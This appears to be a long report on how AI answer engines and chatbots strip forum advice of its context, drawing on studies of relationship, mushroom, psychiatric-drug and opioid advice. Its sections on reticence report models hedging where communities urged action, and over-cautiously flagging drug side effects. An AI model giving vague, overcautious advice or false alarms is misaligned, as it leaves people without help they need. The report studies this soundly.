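The invented harm calculation assumed that 95% of an answer engine's readers who act on dangerous advice do so before seeing a correction. If the only correction is in the original thread, 95% seems realistic or even slightly low, based on the click figures. But readers can also hear a correction from someone else. KFF's March poll found that 58% of people who had asked AI about their physical health later followed up with a doctor or other provider. The poll didn't establish whether they did so before acting on the advice, and a forager who is about to cook what they picked is unlikely to book an appointment first.

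There is less evidence about the chance that a reader acts on the advice, which the calculation set at 20% for both audiences. The 14% figure counts people who skipped a visit at least once in a month. It covers only one kind of action and doesn't measure how often people act on any single answer. The surveys also don't give a figure for forum readers, which a comparison would need.

*Safe for Whom?* suggests that the chance of harm varies a good deal from one reader to another, so a single value of 10% understates the risk to the most vulnerable readers. However, its scores are not probabilities, and nobody can convert a fall from 5 to 3 into a number of injuries.

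The share of readers who lack the assumed knowledge made the largest difference in the calculation, but none of these studies measured it. The closest figure is from KFF's June poll, in which 56% of adults were confident they could tell true from false health information in a chatbot's answer. Confidence was higher among people who used AI for health at least monthly (69%) than among those who used it occasionally or never (51%). Frequent users may have become better at spotting mistakes, or they may just feel more comfortable with the answers. To find out, researchers would have to test what readers know about a subject before they see the advice.

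Some of these factors may also be linked. If people without a doctor are more vulnerable, slightly more trusting and less likely to hear a correction, their risk is higher than the average.

### A chatbot can ask, but does it?

An old forum thread gives the same advice to every reader, even one on another continent, but a chatbot can ask where the mushroom grew, remember from an earlier conversation that the user is a beginner, and explain what an experienced forager would leave unsaid. At least in principle, it could ask the questions that the volunteers in Poisons Help require people to answer.

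Good evidence suggests that models use personal details when they have them. *Safe for Whom?* found that five details were enough to make answers to highly vulnerable readers noticeably safer. In *HelpBench*, models scored almost as well on questions from people who described the precautions they had already taken (81%) as on other questions (82%), even though those descriptions gave the models more to take into account. Users can also supply far more than five details. In KFF's March poll, 41% of AI health users had uploaded personal medical information, such as test results or doctor's notes. Members of a patients' forum would seldom share so much of their medical records.

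There is much less evidence that chatbots ask for information they lack. The weight-loss answer included no questions for the reader. Kempermann and colleagues reproduce another answer, about whether to save or invest a small inheritance. In the profile, the reader is a single father with no savings and expensive credit card debt. The chatbot invites him to describe his debts and savings, but only after giving a complete plan that begins by putting all the money into savings. The researchers object that his debt would cost him more than the savings earned. This objection is a little harsh, because the plan's next step is to pay off expensive debts. Still, a question about debt at the start would have removed the problem, and a reader who is satisfied with the plan may never reach the invitation at the end.

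Two examples can't show how often chatbots ask about a user's circumstances before answering. Neither *Safe for Whom?* nor *HelpBench* could measure this, because each test consisted of one question and one answer. Kempermann and colleagues also left out the memory features of ChatGPT and Claude, which might reveal an illness that the user mentioned weeks earlier. If the allegations in the lawsuit over Sam Nelson's death are true, memory doesn't guarantee safety.

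The advantage also depends on which product people use. In the Gallup survey, 61% of recent users of AI for health had used a general chatbot and 55% had used AI built into web search, such as Google's AI Overviews. Someone who reads an AI Overview gets the answer along with the search results, before there is any chance to ask about the mushroom.

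## When the model is more cautious than the community

A model that knows little about its reader may give milder advice than the community did, to be safe. In the invented mushroom thread, a local expert told the newcomer to wait and bring the mushroom to the club. An answer engine might turn this into "you may wish to consult an expert". That sounds careful, but it leaves out the instruction to wait, which a reader who is about to cook the mushroom needs.

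When a situation calls for prompt action, an answer that only encourages reflection can leave the reader in danger. General advice can do similar harm if it replaces the community's specific knowledge, such as which symptom means a patient should ring the doctor today.

### Naming the harm without saying "leave"

The largest study of this problem uses r/relationship_advice, a Reddit forum whose members are known for telling people to end relationships. *Recognition Without Authorization* (Van Nuenen, 2026) collected 11,565 posts from October 2025 to January 2026 and took the highest-voted substantial comment on each as the community's advice. It then gave the text of each post, without the title or any instructions, to four models: OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Mistral's Ministral 8B and DeepSeek v3.2. All four are cheap to run and well behind today's best models.

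One woman posted that her husband monitored her phone, criticised her friendships and had begun timing her trips to the grocery store. The top commenter called this "controlling behavior", told her she didn't need his permission to live her life, and ended, "Start making an exit plan." GPT-4.1-nano replied that it was understandable that she felt "frustrated and constrained", and suggested an open conversation about boundaries and perhaps couples counselling.

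To compare thousands of such replies, van Nuenen counted words and phrases from prepared lists. The main measure was the leave ratio:

leave ratio = leave words / (leave words + stay words)

The leave words included "break up", "divorce" and "get out", and the stay words included "communicate", "forgive" and "couples therapy". Other lists covered confidence, therapy vocabulary, and phrases that permit an action ("you can leave") or affirm a feeling or entitlement ("you deserve better").

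| Measure | Top Reddit comments | Range across the four models |
|---|---|---|
| Leave ratio | 0.58 | 0.20 to 0.40 |
| Confident words, as a share of confident and hedging words | 0.42 | 0.15 to 0.28 |
| Therapy words per 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) | 2.4 | 4.7 to 11.0 |
| Phrases permitting action for each phrase of affirmation | 5 | 0.2 to 0.4 |

The models used terms such as "toxic" and "gaslighting" about as often as the commenters did. They seemed to identify many of the same problems but were much less likely to tell the person to do something about them.

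The community agreed strongly on only 153 of the 11,565 posts, meaning that at least 70% of the substantial comments contained leave language. On those posts, the top comments had a leave ratio of 0.87, compared with 0.57 for Gemini, 0.56 for DeepSeek, 0.37 for GPT-4.1-nano and 0.34 for Ministral. The models averaged 0.46, which is the basis for van Nuenen's finding that they recommended leaving at roughly half the human rate on posts about abuse or safety threats.

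That description is a little too strong. The 153 posts also include cases of infidelity, and only about 43 (28%) were mainly about controlling behaviour. The ratio also counts words rather than recommendations, so "Leave him, and don't agree to couples therapy" scores only 0.5 even though it clearly recommends leaving. However, two people who compared 50 pairs of replies confirmed the general direction. In the 20 pairs where both saw a clear difference in how strongly the replies favoured leaving, they always agreed on which reply favoured it more. The models were therefore probably less inclined to recommend leaving, but "half" is not a reliable estimate of the difference.

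### Are the models just uncertain?

Identifying harm made some difference to the models' advice, but it closed little of the gap with the community. Van Nuenen tested whether the models' caution might reflect doubt about a stranger's incomplete account of a relationship, using 891 posts that all four models had assigned to a category of harm in a separate task. On these posts, the models' leave ratio was 0.39, against 0.64 for the community. The models' ratio was 0.28 on posts that no model had assigned to a category of harm.

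A second test is less convincing. As van Nuenen raised the level of agreement required among commenters from 50% to 90%, the gap between the community and the models widened. If the models had merely been unsure, they should have moved closer to the community on its clearest cases. But choosing posts because the comments contain leave words guarantees a high human score. The models also responded to the clearer cases, with their average rising from 0.30 on all posts to 0.46 on the 153, about half the human figure in both sets.

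A model could also be as sure as the community that a husband is controlling and still be unsure what his wife should do. She may have no money of her own, or he may become violent if she leaves.

Even real doubt doesn't always justify a mild answer. Suppose that p is the chance that a relationship is dangerous, H is the harm that leaving would then prevent, and C is the cost of leaving a relationship that was safe. Leaving is the better choice when

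p × H > (1 − p) × C

If H is nine times C, this holds whenever p is above 10%, so an adviser could think danger unlikely and still have good reason to say "leave". The calculation assumes that leaving is safe. If leaving might provoke an attack, H is smaller, and the person needs a plan before anything else.

The models could also be more direct when asked. Van Nuenen told them to reply to 500 posts as a commenter on the forum would, which reduced the gap in leave language by 38% and the gap in hedging by 48%. DeepSeek produced replies such as "DUMP HER", while GPT-4.1-nano kept hedging. The ratio of affirming phrases to phrases permitting action also rose, so the models picked up only part of the forum's style.

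Developers sometimes choose this reticence. OpenAI announced that when someone asks, "Should I break up with my boyfriend?", ChatGPT "shouldn't give you an answer" but should ask questions and help the person weigh the pros and cons. VICE's *ChatGPT Will Now Send You a Wellness Check* dates the announcement to 4 August 2025. Van Nuenen used OpenAI's model through a developer service, not ChatGPT, so this policy may not explain the model's replies.

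Training may also have encouraged inaction more generally. People tend to prefer harm that results from doing nothing to harm that they cause by acting, which psychologists call *omission bias*. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found a stronger omission bias in models than in people, including on everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit. Most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could change with the wording of the question. A model might answer "no" to someone who asked "Should I leave?" and also to someone in the same position who asked "Should I stay?" Cheung and colleagues traced both biases to the extra training that turns models into chatbots, by comparing models with and without it.

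Newer models may have improved. For *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, Ariel and Laban (2026) wrote 230 requests for advice and collected replies from 18 models. Human raters ignored every purely supportive sentence and judged whether a useful answer remained. On the 130 requests designed to tempt a model into offering comfort or encouragement instead of help, GPT-4o failed 17.0% of the time and its successor GPT-5.4 never did. The smaller GPT-4o-mini failed on 32.3%, and GPT-5.4-mini on 2.3%. Relationship questions had the second-highest failure rate of the nine subjects, at 14.1% across all the models.

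Chatbot training evidently doesn't have to make a model evasive, since it reduced the problem in at least one family of models. An early version of the open model OLMo-2 failed on 52.3% of requests that combined distress with a practical obstacle. The rate fell to 13.8% after developers trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers.

However, a reply can pass this test and still be less direct than the forum. If it includes a list of questions to consider before a break-up, that list remains when the supportive sentences are removed. To find out whether the newest models still avoid saying "leave", somebody would have to give them van Nuenen's posts.

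### Is the forum too quick to say "leave"?

The forum may be giving the worse advice. Its members hear one side of a story, can't check whether the person has anywhere to go, and seldom find out what happened next. Readers vote for certainty, so the top comment is likely to be blunter than a friend's advice. Van Nuenen treats the forum as an extreme case for comparison, not as a standard of good advice.

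Some of the community's verdicts look hasty. A 19-year-old woman with severe anxiety about large groups wrote that her boyfriend insisted on spending every weekend with his family. The top comment began, "Girl run!!!" Three of the four models classified the post as an ordinary disagreement about family or effort, which seems at least as reasonable given so little information.

Forum members also agree most readily about familiar stories. Controlling behaviour was the subject of 28% of the high-agreement posts but only 8% of all posts. Family conflict, emotional dependency and cultural differences were much less common in the high-agreement posts than in the forum as a whole. This could mean that members recognise real danger when they see it, or that they have a ready-made answer for certain kinds of story. Van Nuenen's data can't show which explanation is right, because nobody followed up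 with the people who asked.

For abuse, the choice between "leave" and "talk it over" is too narrow. In *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026) asked experts to rate chatbots' answers to questions about partners who use phones, trackers or shared accounts to control someone. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and two chatbots built for survivors of abuse, using instructions that emphasised safety. Even so, 60% of the answers omitted a critical safety warning. Some of the 114 survivors who reviewed answers objected that the chatbots had not considered whether the abuser might escalate, and advice that only says "leave" has the same fault. Prakash and colleagues also cite earlier findings that forums and friends sometimes give survivors unsafe advice.

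Models can offer something better than either. One test prompt in *Evaluating the Clinical Safety of LLMs* (2025) came from a wife who had bruises after fights with her husband, who said she was overreacting. Some of the replies it reproduces put her physical safety first and refer her to a domestic violence hotline. The leave ratio would not count that referral, because "hotline" is on neither list of words. But a hotline worker trained in domestic violence can ask about money, children and weapons before discussing how to leave. Advice to have an open conversation with a violent partner does not provide that protection.

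### General tips in place of particular knowledge

An answer can also be too bland because it lacks detail. *Lived Experience Not Found* (Chandra, Sriraman and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of this problem in answers about the side effects of psychiatric drugs. Three annotators with backgrounds in psychiatry reviewed 239 Reddit posts from 2019 and decided that 133 described an adverse reaction. A doctor and nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote replies to those posts.

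Despite the title, the study compared the models' advice with the doctor's, not with advice from other patients. It is therefore evidence about what the models lacked compared with an experienced clinician, and it can't establish that a patients' forum would have done better.

GPT-4o split each model's reply into separate suggestions for reducing harm and checked which of them agreed with the doctor's reply. It then judged whether each suggestion was practical, relevant to the person, specific and clear. Medical experts reviewed a sample of these judgements and mostly agreed with them. The practicality score was

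practicality = suggestions that are practical and agree with the doctor / all suggestions

and the researchers calculated the other three scores in the same way.

| Quality | Doctor | Range across the nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical | 0.83 | 0.57 to 0.68 |
| Relevant | 0.73 | 0.54 to 0.70 |
| Specific | 0.17 | 0.13 to 0.26 |
| Clear | 0.13 | 0.14 to 0.29 |
| Average of the four | 0.46 | 0.35 to 0.44 |

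The models' suggestions were less practical and less relevant than the doctor's, but at least as clear and often more specific. When they departed from the doctor's advice, they mostly offered general tips about things like diet and sleep instead of dealing with the medication. Such tips are harmless in themselves, but a patient with a serious reaction could lose time by trying them first.

However, the formula exaggerates the gap. A practical suggestion gets no credit if the doctor happened not to make it, while all of the doctor's own suggestions count as agreeing. OpenBioLLM-70B was the model closest to the doctor. 71% of its suggestions matched the doctor's and it scored 0.68 for practicality, so nearly all of the matching suggestions must have been practical. It lost points mainly for suggestions the doctor hadn't made, some of which another doctor might have approved.

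The models were also over-cautious when deciding whether a post described an adverse reaction at all. Without worked examples, Claude 3 Opus wrongly identified one in 42% of the posts that described none, and Claude 3 Haiku did so in 97%. Chandra and colleagues warn that false alarms like these could lead patients to stop a treatment they need.

All nine models are now out of date, and a limited search found no published results for newer ones on the same posts. The closest evidence comes from *Performance of a domain-specific large language model in answering patient questions* (Hish, Nagendran and Compton, 2026), in which ten psychiatrists rated ChatGPT's mid-2025 answers to 38 questions about the antidepressant escitalopram. They rated the answers accurate 78.9% of the time and safe 83.4%, but complete only 56.3%. ChatGPT was told to use fewer than 100 words and averaged 45, which probably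 explains some of the omissions. The psychiatrists also agreed only slightly with one another. Research on newer models is scarce more generally. The systematic review *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings* found just four studies of models answering questions from patients or carers.

Peer workers use their own experience of mental illness to support others. In *Large Language Models in Peer-Run Community Behavioral Health Services* (2026), they also worried about AI advice that sounds authoritative but that their clients can't act on. Some clients don't know how to use Google, for example, and one worker had taught several of them to use it. A model without this information may recommend steps that a peer worker wouldn't suggest.

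Training a model on a community's replies can bring its advice closer to the community's. Chandra, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning with Lived Experience*, gathered 4,455 Reddit posts from people seeking mental health support. They had GPT-4.1 combine the comments on each post into a single reply, then trained three small models on most of these replies. Before training, the two general-purpose models relied heavily on suggesting that people soothe themselves or see the problem differently. About 30% of their suggestions matched what the community had recommended on similar posts. Training raised this to nearly 50% and made practical suggestions more common. The third model, already specialised in medicine, rose only from 46% to 48%.

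A match means only that the model and the community made similar suggestions. Chandra and colleagues caution that communities can spread stigma and harmful advice as well as useful experience, and a model trained to resemble them may learn both.

### When departing from the community helped

Forums about opioid addiction show why matching a community's answers can be the wrong goal for a model. Medicines such as methadone are an approved treatment, but some members dismiss them as replacing one drug with another. *Exposure to Content Written by Large Language Models Can Reduce Stigma* (Mittal, Shah and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's answers would leave readers with better attitudes than the forums' own answers.

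The researchers randomly divided American volunteers into three groups. One group read eight Reddit questions about opioid addiction with answers written by GPT-4. Another read the same questions with the top-voted Reddit comments, and the third read nothing. In the main experiment, 2,141 people took part once. In a smaller one, 107 people took part daily for 14 days, with new questions each day. Participants didn't know whether a person or a model had written the answers. Beforehand and afterwards, they rated their agreement with statements about the treatment, people with the addiction, and the addiction itself, including whether recovery is possible.

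Ratings ran from 1 to 5, with higher scores meaning less stigma. The table gives the average change, so a negative number means attitudes became more stigmatising.

| Attitude towards | Length | GPT-4's answers | Reddit's answers | Nothing to read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medication treatment | Once | +0.248 | +0.008 | +0.113 |
| Medication treatment | 14 days | +0.435 | +0.048 | +0.092 |
| People with the addiction | Once | +0.058 | −0.112 | +0.022 |
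| People with the addiction | 14 days | −0.247 | −0.303 | −0.419 |
| The addiction itself | Once | −0.229 | −0.437 | −0.164 |
| The addiction itself | 14 days | +0.193 | +0.058 | −0.022 |

Only attitudes to medication clearly improved. After one session, readers of GPT-4's answers had gained 0.135 points more than people who read nothing, a small effect on a five-point scale. After 14 days the difference was 0.343 points, but each group had only 34 to 39 people, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Attitudes to people with the addiction did not differ significantly between GPT-4's readers and those who read nothing. A single session with GPT-4's answers left people with slightly worse attitudes to the addiction itself than reading nothing did.

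GPT-4 did better against Reddit. After a single session, its readers had significantly less stigmatising attitudes than Reddit's readers on all three measures, although attitudes towards the addiction itself worsened in both groups, only less among GPT-4's readers. GPT-4's more optimistic and supportive language may have helped.

Mittal and colleagues also warn that the answers could harm people who already held very positive views, because those participants' scores tended to fall. Some of that fall is probably a statistical effect, since people who score unusually high on one questionnaire tend to score closer to the average on the next, whatever they read in between.

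The participants were paid survey-takers, not forum members, and nobody measured whether anyone sought treatment. The experiment still suggests that an answer can sound like a community's without repeating its prejudices. The researchers gave GPT-4 the name of each forum and told it to write as an active Reddit user, much as van Nuenen did with relationship advice.

### When agreement deserves deference

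The strongest argument for deferring to a community is that many people have looked at the problem. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet showed that a majority can be more reliable than its individual members. If 11 people are each right 70% of the time and judge independently, a majority of them will be right about 92% of the time. But if all 11 rely on the same mistaken belief, their agreement is no better evidence than one person's opinion. Forum members read each other's comments and learn the same rules of thumb, so their judgments are far from independent. Voting doesn't fix this problem, since the Reddit answers used in the opioid experiment were the top-voted ones and still did worse.

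Much depends on what members can know from experience. Someone who has lived with a controlling partner may recognise the next step in a pattern that an outsider would miss, and a patient knows what a side effect feels like. But personal experience on a forum cannot establish whether a treatment prevents deaths, because that requires comparing people who received it with similar people who did not. GPT-4's departure from the opioid forums was well founded because medical research supported the treatment. Even in that case, "the community" is a simplification, as the researchers drew on 19 forums, including one for people who take methadone.

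Communities also learn more when they find out that they were wrong. People who run their own insulin software see their glucose readings within hours, whereas members of r/relationship_advice may never hear whether someone left, or whether leaving helped. Their consensus therefore deserves less trust, but the models' milder advice has no better track record.

So neither matching a community nor softening its advice is a safe general rule. A system needs a reason to follow the community on a particular point, such as its members' relevant first-hand knowledge or its record of finding and correcting mistakes, and a reason to depart from it, such as good outside evidence. If it has neither, it can still compare what would happen if each piece of advice were wrong. It can tell the woman whose husband times her shopping that his behaviour is controlling, and how to reach someone who can help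 her plan safely, without first accepting a forum's verdict on her marriage or reaching its own.

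## Ways to carry the context along, and what is known about them

A newcomer who asks about a mushroom on a forum sees other members' questions and objections along with the answer. Companies, moderators and researchers have tried or suggested several ways to give readers of an answer engine some of the same protection. The evidence for these remedies is limited, because most of the relevant tests measure safety only indirectly, such as by how closely an answer matches its sources, and some of the remedies are only proposals.

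| Remedy | What it should restore | Status | Evidence that it helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the community | Who gave the advice, and where | In use at Google and Reddit | A company's statement about clicks on a different label |
| Keeping the thread together | The opening post and any objections | Proposal | Tests with other kinds of text |
| Asking the reader first | The reader's circumstances | Possible in any chatbot | Tests in which researchers supplied the details |
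| Stating the assumed reader | Assumed knowledge | Proposal | Argument only |
| Withholding | Nothing, since it removes the advice | In use at Reddit | Refusal rates, but no measure of harm |
| Community control | The members' say over reuse | Very limited | Argument only |

### A community's name beside its words

In May 2026 Google changed how AI Overviews and AI Mode present forum posts. *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search* (Budaraju, 2026) announced that answers would include previews of public discussions, social media and other first-hand sources. Links to them would show a creator's name or handle, or the name of the community. In Google's example, someone who wants to photograph the northern lights sees quotations from a photography forum about exposure time, with links to the full conversation.

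This restores some of the information about the sender that an answer engine removes. Quotation also gives the model less opportunity to turn one person's experience into a general rule. But Google chose an easy example. A photographer who gets bad advice about exposure can look at the picture and try again, whereas someone who eats the wrong mushroom may die.

A stranger can learn a forum's subject from its name, but not its norms, such as a foraging forum's rule that members must show the gills and stem before anyone answers. A name can also add false authority, as the moderator of r/FamilyMedicine feared when Reddit Answers appeared under a thread there. It doesn't guarantee that a genuine member wrote the post, since the peptide sellers Koebler described were posting in a real community. Showing the one or two most important rules beside the name would probably help more than the name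 alone.

Google's choice of heading is harder to defend. Engadget's *Google's AI search results will now turn to Reddit for expert advice* reports that the company's sample screenshot put the heading "Expert Advice" above quotations from forums, blogs and Reddit. Google later told Engadget that the heading varies. MacRumors' *Google Search AI Mode Gets 'Expert Advice' From Reddit and Social Media* reports that it depends on the query and the response, and gives "Community Perspectives" as an alternative.

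The heading "Expert Advice" implies that everyone quoted under it is an expert, which a username can't show. Some forum members are experts, including many of the volunteers in Poisons Help, but they have proved their skill to people who know the group, not to outside readers. Putting the heading above the forager's hasty "that one is fine" would make a beginner more likely to trust a reply that deserved less trust. "Community Perspectives" is more accurate, but it might make a local expert's warning about a deadly lookalike seem like just another opinion.

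Labels would help more if they led people to the thread. Budaraju reports that in early tests people were "significantly more likely" to click links labelled as coming from their own news subscriptions, but gives no figures. Those people already knew and paid for the source, so the name of an unfamiliar forum may have much less effect. *Reddit CEO Says Google's AI Mode 'Does Not Drive Traffic'* (Southern, 2026) reported the chief executive's complaint in October, five months after the change. Reddit has a commercial interest in complaining, but the low click rates that researchers measured before the change are consistent with the complaint.

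Reddit Answers already has more detailed labels than Google's. According to Goyal and colleagues, a label beside each quotation names the forum and links to the comment, and a panel lists the source threads with their scores and comment counts. The text around the quotations is still a summary written in a single voice. The audit found that first-person words such as "I" were much rarer in this text than in the comments behind it, so a reader could see the forum's name and still miss that the advice was one person's account.

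### Keeping the thread together

A system could also give the model more of the discussion. After finding a promising comment, it would fetch the opening post, the message the comment answers and the replies beneath it. It would add the date and the forum's description and rules, and pass everything to the model as one unit. In the forager's thread, the model would receive "that one is fine" together with the newcomer's description of the find and the local expert's warning.

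Reddit's current practice is quite different, even though the company holds every thread in full. Goyal and colleagues took 10,000 questions from posts in 20 advice forums and put each one to Reddit Answers three times. A typical answer combined posts from about seven communities. For questions from the ten large forums, only 17.7% of the retrieved posts came from the question's original forum, and for the ten smaller forums the figure was 15.7%. About two-thirds of the posts retrieved for the smaller forums' questions came from larger communities.

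Drawing on several communities can be useful, because clinicians and patients know different things about a drug, but it also means that no single set of norms applies to the answer. Reddit Answers wasn't obviously finding better material elsewhere, since only 5.0% of the posts it retrieved were closer in meaning to the question than the original post was. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because the researchers wrote each question from the original post, so the two were bound to be similar.

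The way the system chose comments within a thread is more worrying. It strongly favoured prominent comments and direct replies to the opening post. A correction often replies to the comment it corrects, so it sits one level further down and may have few votes. A system that selects this way could easily include a mistake and miss the correction. The audit didn't count corrections, so nobody knows how often this happens.

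The selection also changed from one run to the next:

| When the same question was asked twice | Large forums | Smaller forums |
|---|---|---|
| Both runs retrieved identical sources | 41.8% | 24.6% |
| The answers were nearly identical, given identical sources | 89.6% | 74.8% |

When the sources differed, the answers were almost never close to identical. So two beginners with the same question could get different advice, one with the warning about a lookalike and one without. Better instructions for writing the answer would not fix this, because most of the variation arises before the model starts writing.

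Judging by tests on other material, keeping the thread together would probably help. The models that Singha Roy and colleagues tested made the fewest misleading claims when they had both the full documents and an instruction to match their claims to the evidence. This suggests that a system needs to give the model the objections and also tell it to use them. In *VASTU*, adding forum context helped models only modestly.

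On Reddit, a forum's rules may be the easiest part of its context to add. The company is testing Rules Hub, which lets moderators choose which of their rules Reddit should enforce automatically. It had tried this with around 700 communities by August, according to Social Media Today. Software that can check a post against a rule must have the rule in a usable form, so Reddit could presumably supply it to Reddit Answers too, though there is no sign that it does.

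Even a complete thread omits some of what kept the advice safe. A system that reads only text can't use the photographs, and forum members may not have mentioned the lookalike if they all knew about it. A complete thread also includes the original poster's location, illness or drug use. The model should use these details to work out whom the advice was for, but leave out of its answer whatever would identify the person.

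### Asking, or saying whom the advice was for

Threads contain information about the original poster, but an answer engine also needs information about its own reader. It could collect more data in advance, such as past conversations, files, location and calendar entries. Moss and colleagues argue that this falls short because such data doesn't show what situation the person is in now. They recommend that developers rely more on interaction with the user, and mention that some developers have been testing models that ask users for missing information.

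The best evidence that asking readers for details could make advice safer is indirect. In *Safe for Whom?*, extra details about the reader made answers safer, but the researchers supplied those details. The study therefore doesn't show whether a model would ask for them or whether people would reply.

A model should ask a question only if the possible replies would lead to different advice. If someone wants to identify a mushroom, for example, it's worth asking where they found it, because the lookalikes vary from place to place. A sensible first question is whether anyone has eaten it, because if a child has already swallowed some, the parent needs the number of a poison centre before any questions about gills.

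An AI Overview appears before the reader can answer a clarifying question. The system could instead state whom the advice was for, which the original readers already knew, with a sentence such as "this was advice for people who already have a confirmed diagnosis and a doctor monitoring them". This sentence should come first, because a reader may act on the instructions before reaching a caution at the end, as could happen with the weight-loss answer in *Safe for Whom?*.

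A caveat is safer if it gives a condition that readers can check, such as "someone who knows the species in your area has examined this mushroom". "This is for experienced foragers" would not have stopped many of the people poisoned in northern California last winter, because they had foraged abroad and could reasonably have thought themselves experienced.

The system also has to work out what the original readers knew, which forum members rarely write down. AndroidAPS is an exception, because it publishes the objectives that users must complete to unlock features. A model could say which objective a feature requires, and the app would keep the feature locked for anyone who hadn't completed it. Most communities have no such list, so the model would have to guess, and a confident guess that leaves out one requirement could reassure someone who doesn't meet it.

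### Leaving the advice out

An answer engine can also withhold some advice. Reddit restricted "Related Answers" after the kratom and heroin incident, and Reddit Answers excludes private and adult communities.

The audit suggests that Reddit Answers withholds answers rarely but consistently. It refused about 1.06% of the questions, and it made the same decision in all three runs on 99.5% of all questions. Not every refusal concerned danger. In response to one first-person question, the system said it had no physical body and so couldn't go to an emergency room or experience anxiety, apparently because it had interpreted the question as being about itself. The researchers had removed posts marked as adult before writing their questions, so the refusal rate for questions about drugs could be much higher.

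Withholding advice protects people who might have misused it, but it doesn't make someone who is going to use a drug tonight any safer. Without an answer from an answer engine, they may rely on a friend's guess or on a seller. Excluding a whole community removes its warnings along with its worst posts. If a harm reduction forum is classed as adult content, for example, its members' most careful advice is excluded too.

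The case for showing harm reduction advice depends partly on how much of its context the system can keep. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 people ask about a drug. Some will take it regardless, and good advice would save 10 of them from harm. The same advice would encourage some undecided people to take the drug, and 4 of them would come to harm. Withholding it would therefore prevent 4 injuries but allow 10. If the answer has lost the qualifiers that made the advice useful, however, it might save only 2 people and still harm 4, and withholding it would be better.

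These numbers are guesses, and a company would need to know who asks such questions to replace them. It can often avoid the choice by withholding only part of an answer. Some information is useful to almost everyone, such as which symptoms need an ambulance and how to reach a harm reduction service. The system could give this to every reader and leave the instructions to a service or forum where somebody can ask the reader questions first.

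### What a forum can control

According to Slashdot, the moderator who reported the heroin answer wanted Reddit to disable the feature in medical and mental health forums or let their moderators opt out. In October 2025 moderators could not disable it or opt out, and Engadget reported that Reddit did not seem to be planning any such controls.

They probably still can't. Releasebot's *Reddit Release Notes* (2026), a collection of Reddit's announcements, lists no switch for Reddit Answers between March and early November. This is weak evidence, because the collection has gaps and Reddit may have announced a control elsewhere. Over the same period, Reddit extended its AI search, for example by testing an "Ask" tab among the ordinary search results.

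Reddit does let moderators control some other features. They can decide who may post video comments in their forum, and can turn off the setting that shows the forum in the feeds of larger related communities, which PiunikaWeb (2026) reports is on by default. A control for Reddit Answers therefore seems technically possible.

One switch would not be enough, though, because a forum might want to keep AI answers off its own pages or keep its members' posts out of answers shown elsewhere. The first would prevent the forum from seeming to endorse the answers, but would not change what Reddit Answers tells people elsewhere. The second would protect members' posts from reuse, but the system would then answer from other forums, which already supply more than four-fifths of its sources. If the most careful forums withdrew their posts, the answers could get worse.

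In principle, a forum could leave Reddit Answers by becoming private or adult, since the system excludes both, but Reddit has made this harder. Tech.co's *Reddit Moderators Rebel Against a New Anti-Protest Policy* reports that in 2024 the company stopped letting moderators change a community's type whenever they liked, after some had done so in protest. Going private would also shut out the newcomers a foraging forum exists to help.

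Moderators have more control over what members write. Reddit's guidance tool can remind people of a forum's requirements before they submit a post, and since May it has been able to vary the reminder by type of post. A foraging forum could use it to ask for the location, the habitat and photographs of the whole mushroom, and to ask identifiers to write "the mushroom in these photographs" instead of "that one". These habits make a post easier to understand for anyone who reads it later, with or without an AI system, but they take members' time and don't improve old threads.

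### Terms, licences and blocked crawlers

Individual members have little say over reuse. Reddit's 2024 user agreement let members keep ownership of their posts but gave the company a broad licence to use them and share them with partners. A forager who objects to ChatGPT using their posts is therefore not a party to the deal that allows it.

The law may not help much either. *PETLP* (Oh, Vrakas and colleagues, 2025) explains that under European Union copyright law, research organisations with lawful access to data can collect it for scientific purposes even if a platform's terms forbid this, whereas companies have to follow the terms. It is unclear whether the exceptions for data mining cover training an AI model. Copyright can protect surprisingly short texts, and a European court has held that even an eleven-word extract could qualify if it shows its author's creativity. The forager's seven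 words probably don't qualify. Even if they did, copyright would let the forager object to copying but wouldn't protect a reader who relied on the same advice in different words.

Site owners can use a file called robots.txt to ask AI crawlers to stay away. McKay and Spina (2026), in *AI is eating website traffic, websites are blocking AI*, point out that some AI companies may ignore the request. They also note that AI Overviews are less likely to link to sites that block AI crawlers, even when the system can still use those sites' content. This is worse for readers, who may then get the advice without a link to the discussion it came from.

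Blocking crawlers can also change which advice remains available to answer engines. Sites that publish misinformation are much less likely to block crawlers, according to McKay and Spina. If mushroom clubs blocked crawlers and sellers of dubious remedies did not, answer engines would have less good material to work with. A forum on a shared platform can't make this decision itself, because the company that owns the site controls the file that sets the rules for crawlers.

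Reddit is now restricting access in a different way. Fischer (2026), in *Reddit moves to logged-in experience as AI eats search*, reports that the site will gradually require most visitors to log in, partly to stop unauthorised scraping. People who follow a link from a search engine will still see the linked page, so readers should still be able to check an answer against its thread. Reddit will also continue to license posts to other companies. The change gives Reddit more control over who receives the posts, but does not by itself keep a reply attached to its thread.

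Reddit's licences could require partners to retrieve replies together with the comment they answer, show the date and forum, and stop using posts that moderators have removed. In the terms of contextual integrity, the contract would then include some of the community's transmission principles. Reddit's chief executive told Fischer that the way other platforms use and display its data can affect the experience of Reddit itself, which suggests that the company cares about more than the fee. Nothing public shows that Reddit's licences contain these conditions, and outsiders may soon find it harder to check, because remaining public access to the programming interface through which Goyal and colleagues collected 14.68 million comments ends in March 2027.

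### Measures proposed under contextual confidence

Jain and colleagues give a longer list of measures in their work on contextual confidence. They divide the measures into those that help people identify the context of a message and those that protect messages from reuse outside it. Within each group, some measures are meant to restore context where people have lost it, and others to set higher expectations for the future. All are untested proposals, and the paper is mostly about establishing norms rather than enforcing them.

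Content provenance, one of the measures for *identifying* context, means keeping a record of where something came from. For forum advice, this would be a fuller version of Google's labels and would have the same weakness, since someone outside the community may not understand the source. Watermarks, which mark text or images as AI-generated, would help even less, because a reader of an AI Overview already knows that a machine wrote it.

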